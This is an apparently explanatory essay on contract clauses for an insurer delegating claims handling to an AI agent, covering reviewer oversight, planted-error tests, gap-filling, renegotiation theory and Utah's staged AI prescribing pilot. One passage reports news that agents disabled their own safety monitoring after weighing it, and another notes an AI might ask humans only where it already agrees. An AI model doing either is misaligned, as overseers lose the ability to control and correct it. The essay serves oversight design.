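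A contractual minimum therefore has to bind the insurer as well as the claims company. At 15 minutes a claim, six people can handle 3,360 decisions a month, and 15,000 decisions would need 27 people. If the insurer doesn't hire them, 11,640 claims will be waiting at the end of the first month. The delay is bad for policyholders, but they know they are waiting and can complain, whereas a person refused after a three-minute review cannot tell how short the review was. The insurer could also shorten the queue by having the agent pay more small claims in full, which the clause allows without a reviewer as long as the total stays within $3,000.

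### Checks to write into the agreement

It is easier to check whether there are enough reviewers for the workload than whether they are paying attention. A minimum reading time for each file encourages reviewers to leave the file open while they do something else, and it wastes time on easy claims. A monthly average of time per decision, calculated from payroll hours and the number of decisions, is harder to fake and lets a reviewer spend five minutes on one claim and an hour on the next.

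The companies need to compare the rate of changed drafts with an estimate of how often the agent's proposals are wrong. Suppose reviewers change 1% of the 1,500 proposals, or 15. They may have caught every error if 1% of the proposals were wrong, but they missed at least 135 if 10% were. To estimate the error rate, the companies can use the claims that adjusters already decide from scratch each month to keep up their skills. They can draw 300 of these claims at random from the reserved decisions and have the agent make a proposal for each that the adjuster doesn't see. Assuming the adjusters are right, there should be about 3 disagreements if the agent is wrong 1% of the time and about 30 if it is wrong 10% of the time. A senior adjuster can review each disagreement and decide whether the adjuster or the agent was right.

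The existing clause asks only for a provisional decision, which a hurried reviewer can supply with one click. Requiring her to record a reason and the document that supports it before the draft appears forces her to open the file. Comparing her decisions before and after she sees the agent's recommendation also shows how it affects her. Say reviewers at first disagree with the agent on 150 claims and then switch to its view on 120. If a later check finds that the agent was right on 90 of those 120 and wrong on 30, its advice corrected 90 decisions and spoiled 30. If it was right on only 30 and wrong on 90, the companies should stop showing the recommendation. Reviewers may still write "policy exclusion applies" every time, so somebody has to read a sample of the reasons.

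The most direct way to test reviewers' attention is to plant errors. An independent tester takes real files, introduces a mistake of a kind the agent has made before, and puts them in the queue. For example, a file might recommend refusing a claim because a leak was gradual, when the omitted documents include a plumber's report of a sudden burst. The software must stop any letter or payment that results. If a team catches 30 of 50 such files in a month, its catch rate is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Three months of results give a more reliable estimate.

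The planted files also give reviewers a better reason to look for mistakes. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a reviewer reads about a hundred files to find one mistake. Planting 50 errors among 1,550 files raises the share of files with errors to about 4%. At 15 minutes each, the planted files take 12.5 of the team's 840 hours. Staff may resent a test they see as a trap, so the insurer should tell them about it beforehand and use the results to adjust workloads before it blames anyone. Staff who know about the test may also learn to recognise planted files, and the catch rate would then overstate how many real errors they find.

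The companies could add these paragraphs to their clause:

> 7. Each month, the Insurer must provide enough reviewer time to average at least 15 minutes per decision under paragraph 4. When that time runs out, further decisions must wait.
> 8. Before the software displays a recommendation, the reviewer must record a provisional decision, a reason for it and the document that supports the reason.
> 9. Each month, an independent tester must place 50 files with known errors among the claims for review. The software must block any message or payment that results from these files.
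> 10. If reviewers find fewer than 70% of these errors over three months, the minimum in paragraph 7 rises to 25 minutes until they find at least 70% over a later three-month period.

With 150 planted files over three months, a team that really catches 80% of such errors would fail the test by chance less than 1% of the time, and a team that catches 60% would pass about as rarely. The longer minimum helps only if the reviewers were short of time. If their catch rate stays low with the 25-minute minimum, the insurer should check what the reviewers see on the screen and whether they know the policies well enough to disagree with the agent.

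## What to do when the agreement is silent

A policyholder claims $3,400 for a flooded kitchen. That afternoon her own AI agent sends the claims company's agent an offer: she will withdraw the claim and file one for $2,900 instead, if the money arrives by six o'clock. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The two companies' clause gives no clear answer. Its list of delegated tasks includes "correspondence with policyholders about their claims", which the drafters added so the agent could ask for missing photographs. The agent may pay a claim of up to $3,000 in full, and $2,900 would be the full amount of the new claim. But only a person may pay less than the amount claimed, and $2,900 is less than the old claim. No paragraph mentions bargaining or other people's software.

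### What most parties would have wanted

The duty to keep promises doesn't help much here, because neither company promised anything about bargaining. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) cites Richard Craswell's argument that theories of contract based on promising give no guidance on how courts should fill gaps. Economists usually ask what the parties would have agreed if negotiating had cost them nothing. A default rule that supplies the term most parties would have agreed saves them the trouble of writing it.

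Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, explain why the state might supply such rules. Two companies that solve a contracting problem pay the whole cost of a solution that others can copy. As an invented example, suppose a rule on bargaining between AI agents would be worth $3,000 to each of 400 pairs of companies, and drafting it would cost one pair $10,000 or a legislature $40,000. No pair would draft the rule alone, but a public rule would be worth $1.2 million in total. If only ten pairs wanted the rule, it would be worth $30,000, less than the legislature would spend, so the legislature should not draft it.

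Schwartz and Scott think that a good default rule must cover only a few possible situations, be fairly simple, and suit many different parties, and that few rules do. One that seems to qualify excuses a seller from paying damages when a fire destroys its factory before it can make specialised goods. The rule covers only two situations, fire or no fire, and the buyer usually knows better than the seller what to insure. But even this rule becomes complicated once it has to deal with supply shortages, new regulations and sellers who can still serve some of their customers. US commercial law therefore uses the broad standard of whether performance has become "impracticable".

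A default rule on bargaining between agents would probably fail because parties differ too much. A phone insurer might welcome quick deals on thousands of $150 claims, while a home insurer might worry that policyholders with better software would get more than their neighbours. Schwartz and Scott argue in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that the common-law defaults that businesses do accept work in almost any context. For example, a court needs only the market price and the contract price to apply the usual rule on damages.

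A simple default might be that an AI agent has only the powers somebody has clearly given it. The companies' list of permitted tasks already works this way, but people could still disagree about what the general wording on correspondence allows.

### A default that makes the informed side speak up

Lawmakers can also choose a default because one side will dislike it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called this a *penalty default* in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). The better-informed party has to raise the subject or accept an unwelcome term. For example, a buyer generally cannot recover losses that the seller could not have foreseen. A factory owner who would lose $40,000 a day if a part arrived late therefore has a reason to warn the supplier, who can then charge more or take more care.

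Suppose the claims company learns from its supplier that the next model will be able to bargain, and expects this to earn it $60,000 a year. If it tells the insurer, the insurer will want half. If silence in the contract means permission, the claims company does best to say nothing and keep the $60,000. If silence means prohibition, it earns nothing by keeping quiet and $30,000 by telling the insurer.

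The threat can fail when one side has too much bargaining power. Schwartz and Scott note that a party facing a monopolist may hide its expected profits, because the monopolist would raise its price. If the insurer could demand the whole $60,000, the claims company would gain nothing by speaking. A penalty default also cannot reveal information that nobody has, and perhaps neither company imagined that policyholders would send agents of their own.

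The companies may instead have discussed bargaining, failed to agree, and deliberately left it out. In that case, a prohibition gives the insurer a point it could not win in the negotiation. That is a real drawback, but the companies can lift a prohibition later more easily than they can reopen 300 settlements. They also don't need to wait for a legislature because, as Schwartz and Scott point out, parties can write such terms themselves.

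### Broad standards and guiding principles

A court that finds no suitable rule may ask whether the claims company acted "reasonably" or "in good faith". Schwartz and Scott object that such standards work only when the party with discretion is likely to use it to benefit both sides. A claims company that earns a flat fee for each closed file could find almost any quick settlement reasonable.

Firms also opt out of legal standards they dislike. US law treats a merchant's sale as including a promise that the goods are of ordinary quality, but merchants who sell to other merchants routinely disclaim it, and their buyers routinely agree. According to Schwartz and Scott, the standard often only raises the cost of contracting in such deals.

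Schwartz and Scott's argument covers only contracts between firms, and they leave harm to outsiders to other branches of law. The owner of the flooded kitchen is an outsider to the contract between the insurer and the claims company. The term that maximised the two companies' joint profit might let the agent bargain hardest with people who cannot wait. So even if they are right about business contracts, joint profit is a poor guide to filling this gap.

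Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, are more hopeful about general words, provided that the parties choose them. They assume that most people are inclined to be fair-minded and act with integrity, and suggest that writing such norms into the contract as *guiding principles* strengthens this inclination. The earlier working paper of the same title describes a model in which a contract works well until something abnormal happens and the service has to change. Each side then expects the other to be reasonable, but has a self-serving view of what that means. A party that feels cheated may respond by *shading*, or keeping to the letter of the contract while putting in less effort.

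Suppose a new function brings in $90,000, each of two companies thinks it deserves $60,000, and they split the money equally. Each feels $15,000 short. If each then shades its performance by enough to cost the other company half of its own shortfall, or $7,500, together they lose $15,000. If a principle of equity lowers both expectations to $48,000, each feels only $3,000 short, and the combined loss falls to $3,000.

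The evidence consists of case studies and interviews. Frydlinger and Hart (2023) describe parties whose conventional contract had expired more than two years earlier, and who had spent many hours trying and failing to replace it. In 2018 the parties signed a contract with guiding principles, and they report a great improvement since. But they chose the approach themselves, and people who are ready to adopt such principles may already be ready to get along. Frydlinger and Hart accept that the idea needs much more testing.

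The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schwartz and Scott mainly oppose standards that courts or legislatures impose, and would let firms adopt principles if they wished. Frydlinger and Hart focus more on how people behave before anyone goes to court. For the two companies, a principle of fairness could help their managers settle a gap in the agreement by telephone. The companies should not use it to instruct the agent for the hours before the managers speak, because nobody has shown that an agent told to be "fair" would stop and ask.

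### Who should fill the gap

Somebody has to decide what the contract means for the six o'clock offer, and the companies have four candidates.

| Who decides | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | It answers in seconds at almost no cost | It sets the limits of its own powers, and may repeat one mistake hundreds of times |
| The company with the residual control right | It knows the business and can answer the same day | It may read every gap in its own favour |
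| A standing neutral | She has no stake in the answer and gets to know the workflow | She charges a fee and needs several days |
| A court or arbitrator | The decision is binding and can include damages | It may come years after the agent has acted |

Economic theory offers a test for the second row. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise it, joint profit is highest when control goes to the party with the most influence on that profit through decisions no contract can specify. The test might favour the claims company, whose testing and tuning probably matter more than the insurer's record-keeping. But the claims company also gains most from a wide boundary, and the test again ignores the policyholder. It seems safer to give the insurer the right to decide about new tasks, although this creates a risk of hold-up.

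A neutral third party could handle disagreements about what the contract already allows. If a retired claims manager charged a retainer of $2,000 a month and an arbitration cost $150,000, preventing one arbitration about every six years would cover her retainer.

Under Article 20 of the ICC rules, where the rules are silent, the parties' own agreement governs the procedure, and if they have none, the tribunal decides. Under Article 46, in anything the rules do not expressly cover, the tribunal must follow the spirit of the rules and do all it can to produce an award that courts will enforce.

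Wolters Kluwer's article on the ICC rules argues that these two provisions already govern AI, though the rules never mention it, and calls the ICC's framework complete but "simply empty". It treats Article 46 as the operative rule for every matter the text leaves out, not as boilerplate. That seems right, but Article 46 settles only the easy cases. An arbitrator can infer from it that she must not risk the award by relying on unchecked output, but not whether she must tell the parties about an AI-generated timeline.

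The companies could copy the order of decision-makers and add an aim, for example that the insurer must be able to defend each decision to the policyholder. They also need to settle whether a neutral may decide purely on what is fair. Under the ICC rules, a tribunal must take account of trade usages, but may decide purely on fairness only if the parties have agreed to that. Human adjusters haggle every day, so a neutral who looked to trade usage might let the agent haggle too. A neutral who could consider fairness might ask whether the policyholder understood what her software had offered.

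Under one ICC rule, a party that carries on without objecting to a breach of the rules loses its right to object. Copying this rule would be dangerous. Lawyers in an arbitration watch each step, but an insurer with 10,000 claims a month could lose that right by overlooking a line in a report.

If the arbitration agreement does not mention AI, Ciarb's guideline encourages the arbitrators to invite the parties' views at the first case management conference or later. If the parties then disagree about one party's use of AI, the arbitrators can rule on it, weighing savings in time and cost against risks to fairness and confidentiality. But if the parties disagree about a tool that the arbitrators want to use, the arbitrators should not use it. Under Ciarb's template order, a tribunal that misses its 14-day deadline for deciding on a high-risk use of AI must also refrain from that use.

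It makes sense to treat the arbitrators' own tools more strictly, because otherwise they would be ruling on their own request. The claims company is in a similar position when it interprets the limits on its own agent. But Ciarb's fallback causes little disruption because arbitrators can read the documents themselves, whereas a family may be left without a kitchen if the claims agent stops and nobody takes over. The insurer's equivalent fallback is to have a person do the work.

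### Whether the agent can read what the contract implies

People fill many gaps in an agreement without asking anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not account for vases. A human worker with an equally brief contract walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so she treats care for the vase as an *implied term*, which law and custom add to the contract.

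They argue that an AI system needs to learn to consult law and custom in the same way. A list of values isn't enough, because the right answer varies. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the vase may not matter to anyone, but those people may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. The system therefore has to predict what the community would condemn, which is different from learning what one person prefers. It must also weigh that condemnation against an action when it chooses what to do.

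They published this in 2018, and today's language models can explain contract terms and trade customs at length. It is less certain that they act on that knowledge. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. In both cases it described, the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. The company had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring.

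Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that recognising an implied limit is not enough, because these agents raised the right question and then decided to go ahead. Training may help. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its instructions for longer.

Even an agent that understood custom perfectly could be unsure how to handle the kitchen claim, because custom in the trade favours haggling while the contract's rule on reduced payments weighs against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect people to take such hard cases to lawyers and courts; an AI agent can ask a person instead.

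### When to ask and when to act

Suppose that asking a person costs $20 and an act outside the boundary costs $2,000 on average. If p is the chance that an act is outside the boundary, acting without asking has an expected cost of $2,000 × p. This exceeds $20 when p is above 1%, so the agent should ask above that threshold. The threshold is the cost of asking divided by the average cost of an act outside the boundary, so it rises to 10% if such an act costs $200 and falls to 0.1% if it costs $20,000.

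For the kitchen claim, the agent might have a 40% chance of overstepping, which gives an expected cost of $800. Asking could lose the insurer a $500 discount because the offer expires at six, but even then waiting costs at most $520. If the companies count everyone's losses, they should leave out the discount, because the insurer's $500 gain is the policyholder's loss. Leaving it out also protects the insurer from outside agents that set short deadlines to rush a decision.

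Having the agent ask every time might seem prudent. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 9,500 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance of being outside the boundary, and 500 are unusual, each with a 10% chance. Assume for now that people always answer correctly.

| Policy | Cost of asking | Cost of wrong acts | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $119,000 | $119,000 |
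| Always ask | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Ask about the 500 unusual actions | $10,000 | $19,000 | $29,000 |

Asking every time costs more than never asking. At ten minutes a question, it would take about 1,670 hours a month, twice what the insurer's six reviewers have for all their work. They would answer "yes" more than 99% of the time and probably stop reading closely. If they caught only half the wrong acts, each question would be worth half as much, and the threshold for asking would rise to 2%.

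The third policy depends on telling unusual actions from routine ones. An agent that estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is 10% will go ahead expecting an average loss of $10, when the actual average is $200. The OpenAI cases are a reason not to rely on the agent's own estimate. The permission system can instead send certain events to a person automatically, such as a conditional offer, a change in the amount claimed, or a message from another AI agent.

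The number of questions the agent asks is also a poor measure of how careful it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people, and act without asking where it disagrees. The insurer should therefore check a sample of the actions the agent took without asking, as well as the questions it raised.

One general decision can sometimes replace many separate questions. If 300 policyholders' agents make offers each month, separate questions would cost $6,000 a month, while a general decision might take the two companies $500 worth of time. Armesto and Kolb, who proposed the delegation envelope, note that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every individual action. But a person has to make the general decision. An agent that treats one approved settlement as approval for all similar ones repeats the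 mistake OpenAI described.

The companies could add these paragraphs to their clause:

> 11. If this agreement does not clearly allow the Agent to take a step, the Agent must pass the step to a person and tell the policyholder when to expect an answer.
> 12. The Insurer decides whether the Agent may take on a new task. The decision applies only to the claim in question, unless the Insurer states in writing which other claims it applies to.
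> 13. If the companies disagree about what this agreement already allows, either may ask the Neutral, who must decide within ten working days. Until she decides, or if she misses the deadline, a person must carry out the step.
> 14. A company does not accept a breach of the boundary by failing to object to it.
> 15. When they fill a gap, the companies and the Neutral must act honestly and fairly towards each other and the policyholder.

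Paragraph 15 is a guiding principle, and Schwartz and Scott would probably call it too vague to be useful. The agreement depends on it less than it would without paragraphs 11 and 13, which determine what happens while people argue about fairness.

Under this wording, the agent answers the kitchen offer by saying a person will reply the next morning. The reviewer can then pay the $3,400, accept the $2,900, or call the policyholder to ask whether she knows her software offered to give up $500.

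## Why renegotiation goes wrong, and how its rules can be set in advance

Under paragraph 12 of the companies' clause, the insurer decides whether the agent may take on a new task. This stops the claims company from giving the agent new tasks on its own, but also lets the insurer charge for permission.

### The price of a needed consent

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. When listing every right would cost too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, and they define ownership as this purchase. But the other party loses those rights, and this loss distorts its decisions.

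Suppose, with invented figures, that the claims company could spend $300,000 on a better system that would cut its handling costs by $500,000 over the rest of the contract. The saving depends on a wider boundary, so the insurer has to consent. Once the system is built, the claims company can't recover the $300,000, so the companies bargain over the full $500,000. If they split it equally, the claims company gets $250,000 and ends up $50,000 worse off. It foresees this and never builds the system, so the companies miss a joint gain of $200,000.

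They could bargain before the claims company spends the money and take $100,000 each. But then they would have to describe the system in advance and prove later that the claims company had built it. If the contract promised a wider boundary in return for "a better system", the claims company could spend $50,000 on a minor upgrade and demand the wider boundary.

Letting the claims company widen the boundary on its own would solve this problem, because the company would keep the whole $500,000, but it would also go ahead with harmful projects. Suppose the wider boundary costs the insurer $100,000 in complaints and lost customers, and policyholders $250,000 in underpayments. The claims company is liable for losses it causes, but the insurer could hardly prove why a customer left, and policyholders don't claim for underpayments they never notice. The claims company would then make $200,000 from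 a project that loses $150,000 overall.

Companies can divide control between them. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares residual control rights to any other good and notes that splitting them is sometimes more efficient. The insurer could keep the right to refuse a dangerous change without also having the right to set its price.

### Users, AI agents and platforms

Zhang and Xu analyse a similar conflict over AI agents that work inside a person's online account, such as a shopping agent on a retailer's website. They define a *delegation right* as the account holder's right to have software do what she may already do there herself. The software acts in her name and gains no further powers, and she can withdraw her permission at any time.

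Their model has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up her workflow, the provider makes the agent reliable and compliant, and the platform improves its security. They then divide the gains by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

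Under *Platform Control*, the platform can block the agent, so the user and the provider earn nothing without its cooperation. Under *User Control*, they can carry on without it. If they could earn 60 on their own, the bargain would give each of them 10 more than under *Platform Control* and the platform 20 less, so the user and the provider have more reason to invest. But the provider receives only a third of the benefit of preventing fraud, data leaks and overloaded systems, so it still spends too little on safety.

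Under Zhang and Xu's compromise, *Certified Delegation*, a platform may refuse an agent merely for being automated only if the agent's expected risk is above a published limit. They compared the three arrangements using illustrative numbers rather than estimates from a real platform.

| | Platform Control | User Control | Certified Delegation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
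| Expected cost of risks | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Shortfall from the best possible welfare | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% | 0% |

User Control helps only slightly. Certification does better because it makes the provider invest almost twice as much, but the provider would not choose to invest that much without help, such as a subsidy or a lower access fee. The limit also has to be about right, because certification beats both alternatives for only about a sixth of the range that Zhang and Xu tried.

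The model's most doubtful assumption is that the same investment makes an agent both more capable and safer. Under this assumption, a safety test also produces a more useful agent, and in the shopping example almost all the gain comes from that usefulness. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. In the insurance case, capability and safety could conflict, since an agent that learns to bargain with builders can do more good and more harm.

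The basic version also assumes that the certifier measures risk perfectly. With an imperfect test, some unsafe agents pass and some safe ones fail, so Zhang and Xu recommend monitoring after certification and a right of appeal. They warn that a platform running the test may use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

In the insurance case, the insurer corresponds to the platform and the claims company to the provider. The policyholder is not the user, because she never authorised the claims company's agent. She would be the user if she sent her own agent to the insurer's website, as the owner of the flooded kitchen did.

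### What each side feels it deserves

In the theory of hold-up, the companies eventually reach an efficient deal, and the damage comes from the investments they avoided making beforehand. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, think this makes bargaining look too easy. In their account, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, and a party that gets less feels cheated and holds back on its own performance.

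Suppose a new function is worth $100,000 to the insurer and costs the claims company nothing, and the contract leaves the price open. The insurer feels entitled to it for free, and the claims company feels entitled to the full $100,000. At a price of $60,000, the insurer feels shortchanged by $60,000 and the claims company by $40,000. If shading again costs half of each shortfall, the companies lose $50,000 between them. Changing the price doesn't reduce this loss, because it lowers one company's shortfall and raises the other's by the same amount. The companies also can't pay each other to stop shading, because no court can check how willingly somebody cooperates.

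A price fixed at signing leaves nothing to argue about. Hart and Moore think it also seems fair, because several suppliers are competing at that stage and neither side could have done much better elsewhere. But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile deal. In one of their examples, a price of 9 is too low if the seller's cost turns out to be 10, and a price of 10 is too high if the buyer's value turns out to be 9. A contract that allows any price from 9 to 10 makes a deal possible in both cases and leaves at most 1 to argue about.

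Reopening a fixed term can be expensive. Suppose a wider boundary would raise the total value of the contract from $960,000 to $1 million, and shading destroys 10% of the amount in dispute. If the companies argue only about the $40,000 gain, they lose $4,000. If reopening the boundary puts the whole contract in dispute, they lose $100,000, which is more than the gain, so they do better to keep the outdated boundary.

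Hart and Moore prefer the stricter view that any flexibility in price must be in the original contract, because a supplier that has seen the price rise once will expect it to rise again. They add that courts are suspicious of renegotiated prices unless something objective justifies the change, such as an extra service that raises the seller's costs. The claims company could probably justify a higher fee for bargaining with builders, but would find it harder to justify one for having a newer model do the same document check.

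### Testing the theory in a laboratory

Hart and Moore had no direct evidence for their assumptions about behaviour. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested those assumptions on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, the computer formed random groups of two buyers and two sellers. A seller's cost had an 80% chance of being 20 and a 20% chance of being 80, and nobody knew which until after signing.

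Each buyer chose between a rigid contract, with one fixed price, and a flexible one, which let her pick the price later from a range capped at 140. Sellers then competed for the contract as the fixed price, or the bottom of the range, rose from 35 until one of them accepted it. Once both sides knew the cost and the price, the seller delivered either normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

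When the cost was 80, the rigid price was too low for a trade, and each side received 10 instead. Buyers earned more from rigid contracts than from flexible ones, although they would have averaged 86 from rigid contracts and 93 from flexible ones if everyone had cared only about money. The last column of the table comes from further sessions in which the maximum price was 95.

| | Rigid | Flexible, up to 140 | Flexible, up to 95 |
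|---|---|---|---|
| Average price at low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 | 46.8 |
| Normal quality at low cost | 94% | 75% | 81% |
| Normal quality at high cost | No trade | 70% | 95% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 | About 77 |

Sellers with flexible contracts received more money than those with rigid contracts, but delivered low quality more often. A simple dislike of unequal shares can't explain this, because shares were more unequal under the rigid contracts. Narrowing the flexible contract's range removed most of its disadvantage.

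The comparison also depends on how often the fixed price prevents a trade. If people behaved as they did in these sessions, the flexible contract with the wide range would do better than the rigid one once the high cost occurred more than about 48% of the time, and the one with the narrower range would do so above about 26%. A boundary written for an AI model that the supplier replaces every few months may go out of date at least that often, which favours some flexibility within narrow limits.

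Fehr and colleagues also ran sessions without competition, in which a computer drew the terms at random from those the auctions had produced. Under rigid contracts, sellers delivered normal quality 84% of the time, down from 94% with competition, and these contracts were no longer clearly more profitable. The insurer should therefore settle the price of later changes while several claims companies are still bidding. The claims company has less reason to accept a price as fair if the insurer insists on it two years into the contract.

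The experiment is quite different from the insurance case. Only the price was flexible, only sellers could shade, and the participants were strangers who could not renegotiate. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), the same economists acknowledge that earlier studies left out realistic features such as informal agreements. Managers who expect to work together for years may shade less because they fear losing the contract, or more because they have had longer to build up grievances.

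Even so, the theory can help parties choose which terms to fix. Hart and Moore expect parties to restrict the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and to leave more freedom over what the seller does. The two companies could fix the charge for any newly delegated task at $2 to $3 a claim and decide later which tasks to add.

### Setting the rules of the negotiation

Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, accept that the parties will renegotiate. They use the original contract to control how this happens. The contract sets a fallback that applies if the talks fail, and it gives one party all the bargaining power. In their model, this typically leads to efficient investment and good risk-sharing, even though no court can verify what either party invested.

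Suppose the old boundary is the fallback and only the claims company can make offers. It can offer the insurer just enough to agree and keep nearly all of the $500,000, which gives it a reason to build the system. The insurer can count only on what it would get under the fallback, so it will invest only if the investment pays off there. Suppose also that tidying its records would cost the insurer $40,000 and save it $1 on every claim the agent handles. If the fallback lets the agent handle 60,000 claims a year, tidying the records gains the insurer $20,000 in the first year. If the fallback stops the agent, the insurer can't count on any saving and leaves the records as they are.

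A contract can shift bargaining power by making delay expensive for one side. Dewatripont and colleagues mention charging that side penalties for delay, or requiring a deposit that it gets back without interest. If the insurer had to deposit $1 million until the companies agreed, and could otherwise earn 6% a year on it, each month of talks would cost the insurer $5,000.

This would be a bad way to decide whether an agent is safe, because the insurer would pay for every month it spent testing. An insurer that received almost nothing from a $500,000 saving might also feel cheated and start answering the agent's questions slowly. A price set at signing avoids both problems, because the two companies have no price left to negotiate. If the insurer receives $100,000 for its consent, the claims company keeps $400,000, which covers its $300,000 investment.

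### Three fallbacks for an AI boundary

If the companies haven't set a price, how they divide the gain depends largely on the fallback, which could be to keep the old boundary, let the agent's permissions lapse, or widen the boundary automatically. Suppose a lapse would cost the claims company $600,000, because it would have to put people back on the work, and cost the insurer $200,000 in delays. An agreement would then be worth $1.3 million to them together: the $500,000 saving plus the $800,000 in losses they avoid. If they split that equally, each gets $650,000, but $600,000 of the claims company's share is the loss it avoided, so it gains only $50,000 compared with the old boundary.

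| If the talks fail | Claims company's share of the $500,000 | Insurer's share | Danger for policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old boundary stays | $250,000 | $250,000 | An outdated rule stays in force |
| The agent's permissions lapse | $50,000 | $450,000 | Claims wait while people take over |
| The boundary widens automatically | $500,000 | $0 | The agent makes mistakes in tasks nobody approved |

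Only automatic widening gives the claims company enough to cover its $300,000 investment, but it also rewards the company for stalling until the deadline passes. A lapse favours the insurer because it hurts the claims company more. If a lapse cost each of them $400,000, they would again get $250,000 each, but both would be more eager to agree quickly.

These figures apply when the claims company wants to widen the boundary. But if a new model starts misreading exclusions, the insurer will want to narrow it. Keeping the old boundary then favours the claims company, which could demand payment for giving up a permission that is harming policyholders. The insurer therefore needs the right to suspend a task without the claims company's consent.

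The old boundary may also mean something different once the model changes. Permission to "correspond with policyholders" was fairly harmless when the agent could only ask for photographs. The fallback should therefore cover only agent versions the companies have tested.

### When only the supplier knows what the system can do

So far both companies have known what the new system is worth, as Maskin and Tirole's theorem also assumes. But the claims company has tested the system and may know much more about its value than the insurer does.

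Suppose the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the system will save $500,000 and a 20% chance that it will save $350,000, and the insurer can make one final demand. The claims company will always accept a demand for just under $350,000. It will accept a demand for just under $500,000 80% of the time, so the insurer can expect almost $400,000 from asking for that much. The insurer therefore asks for the larger sum, and 20% of the time the companies lose a change that would have benefited both. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the insurer would ask for the smaller sum, and a claims company with a system that saved $500,000 would keep about $150,000 only because the insurer didn't know how much the system saved.

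Private information therefore makes the fallback matter more. When both companies know the value, they always reach a deal, and the fallback affects only how they divide the gain. When one knows more, the talks sometimes fail and the agent has to handle real claims under the fallback. Automatic widening is then the most dangerous choice, because the insurer would be giving more authority to an agent it knows too little about. A lapse encourages the claims company to reveal what it knows, much as a penalty default does, but people would suddenly have to take over up to 10,000 claims a month. Keeping the old boundary for tested versions seems the safest of the three.

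The claims company may also mislead the insurer. Halac, in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, finds that bargaining power affects what an informed party wants to misstate. The claims company gains by understating the savings if the insurer sets the price of its consent, and by overstating the agent's reliability when asking for permission. Fixing the price in advance removes the reason to understate the savings, but the insurer still has to check the agent's reliability for itself.

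The companies could add these paragraphs to their clause:

> 16. The Insurer may refuse a new task under paragraph 12 only because of a risk to itself or to policyholders, and must give its evidence. Either company may ask the Neutral whether the evidence supports the refusal. Schedule B sets the price of consent.
> 17. Until the Insurer consents, the existing boundary applies, and the Claims Company may use only versions of the Agent that have passed the tests in Schedule C.
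> 18. The Insurer may suspend a delegated task at once, but must pay the Claims Company's extra costs if the Neutral finds that it had no reasonable ground.
> 19. The Claims Company must disclose what it knows about the Agent's abilities and failures before it asks for a wider boundary. If it withholds a material fact, the new permission ends.

With a price of $100,000 in Schedule B, the claims company knows before it spends anything that consent would leave it with $400,000. It still risks losing its $300,000 investment if the insurer refuses on safety grounds, so investing makes sense only if it thinks consent is more than 75% likely. The insurer can make consent more predictable by stating in advance what evidence it would accept.

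## Review clauses, staged handovers and capability triggers in use

Utah has already done something close to what the insurer needs to do, which is to state in advance what evidence would justify giving an AI system more authority. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system assesses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment. A state office can waive a rule for one company for a limited time if the field's regulator also approves. For this pilot, it relaxed the rules that normally let only licensed professionals prescribe.

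### Three stages of physician review

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
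| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system may not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that must block the prescription or send the patient to a person. The system may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, and only to adults.

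A hundred patients is a small test. If the system's true rate of agreement were 90%, it would still reach 95% in about 6% of such tests. If the true rate were 95%, it would fall short in about 38% of them. The absence of serious harm is even weaker evidence, because a treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first hundred. After 600 patients without serious harm, a rate above 0.5% becomes unlikely, which may be good enough for acne cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

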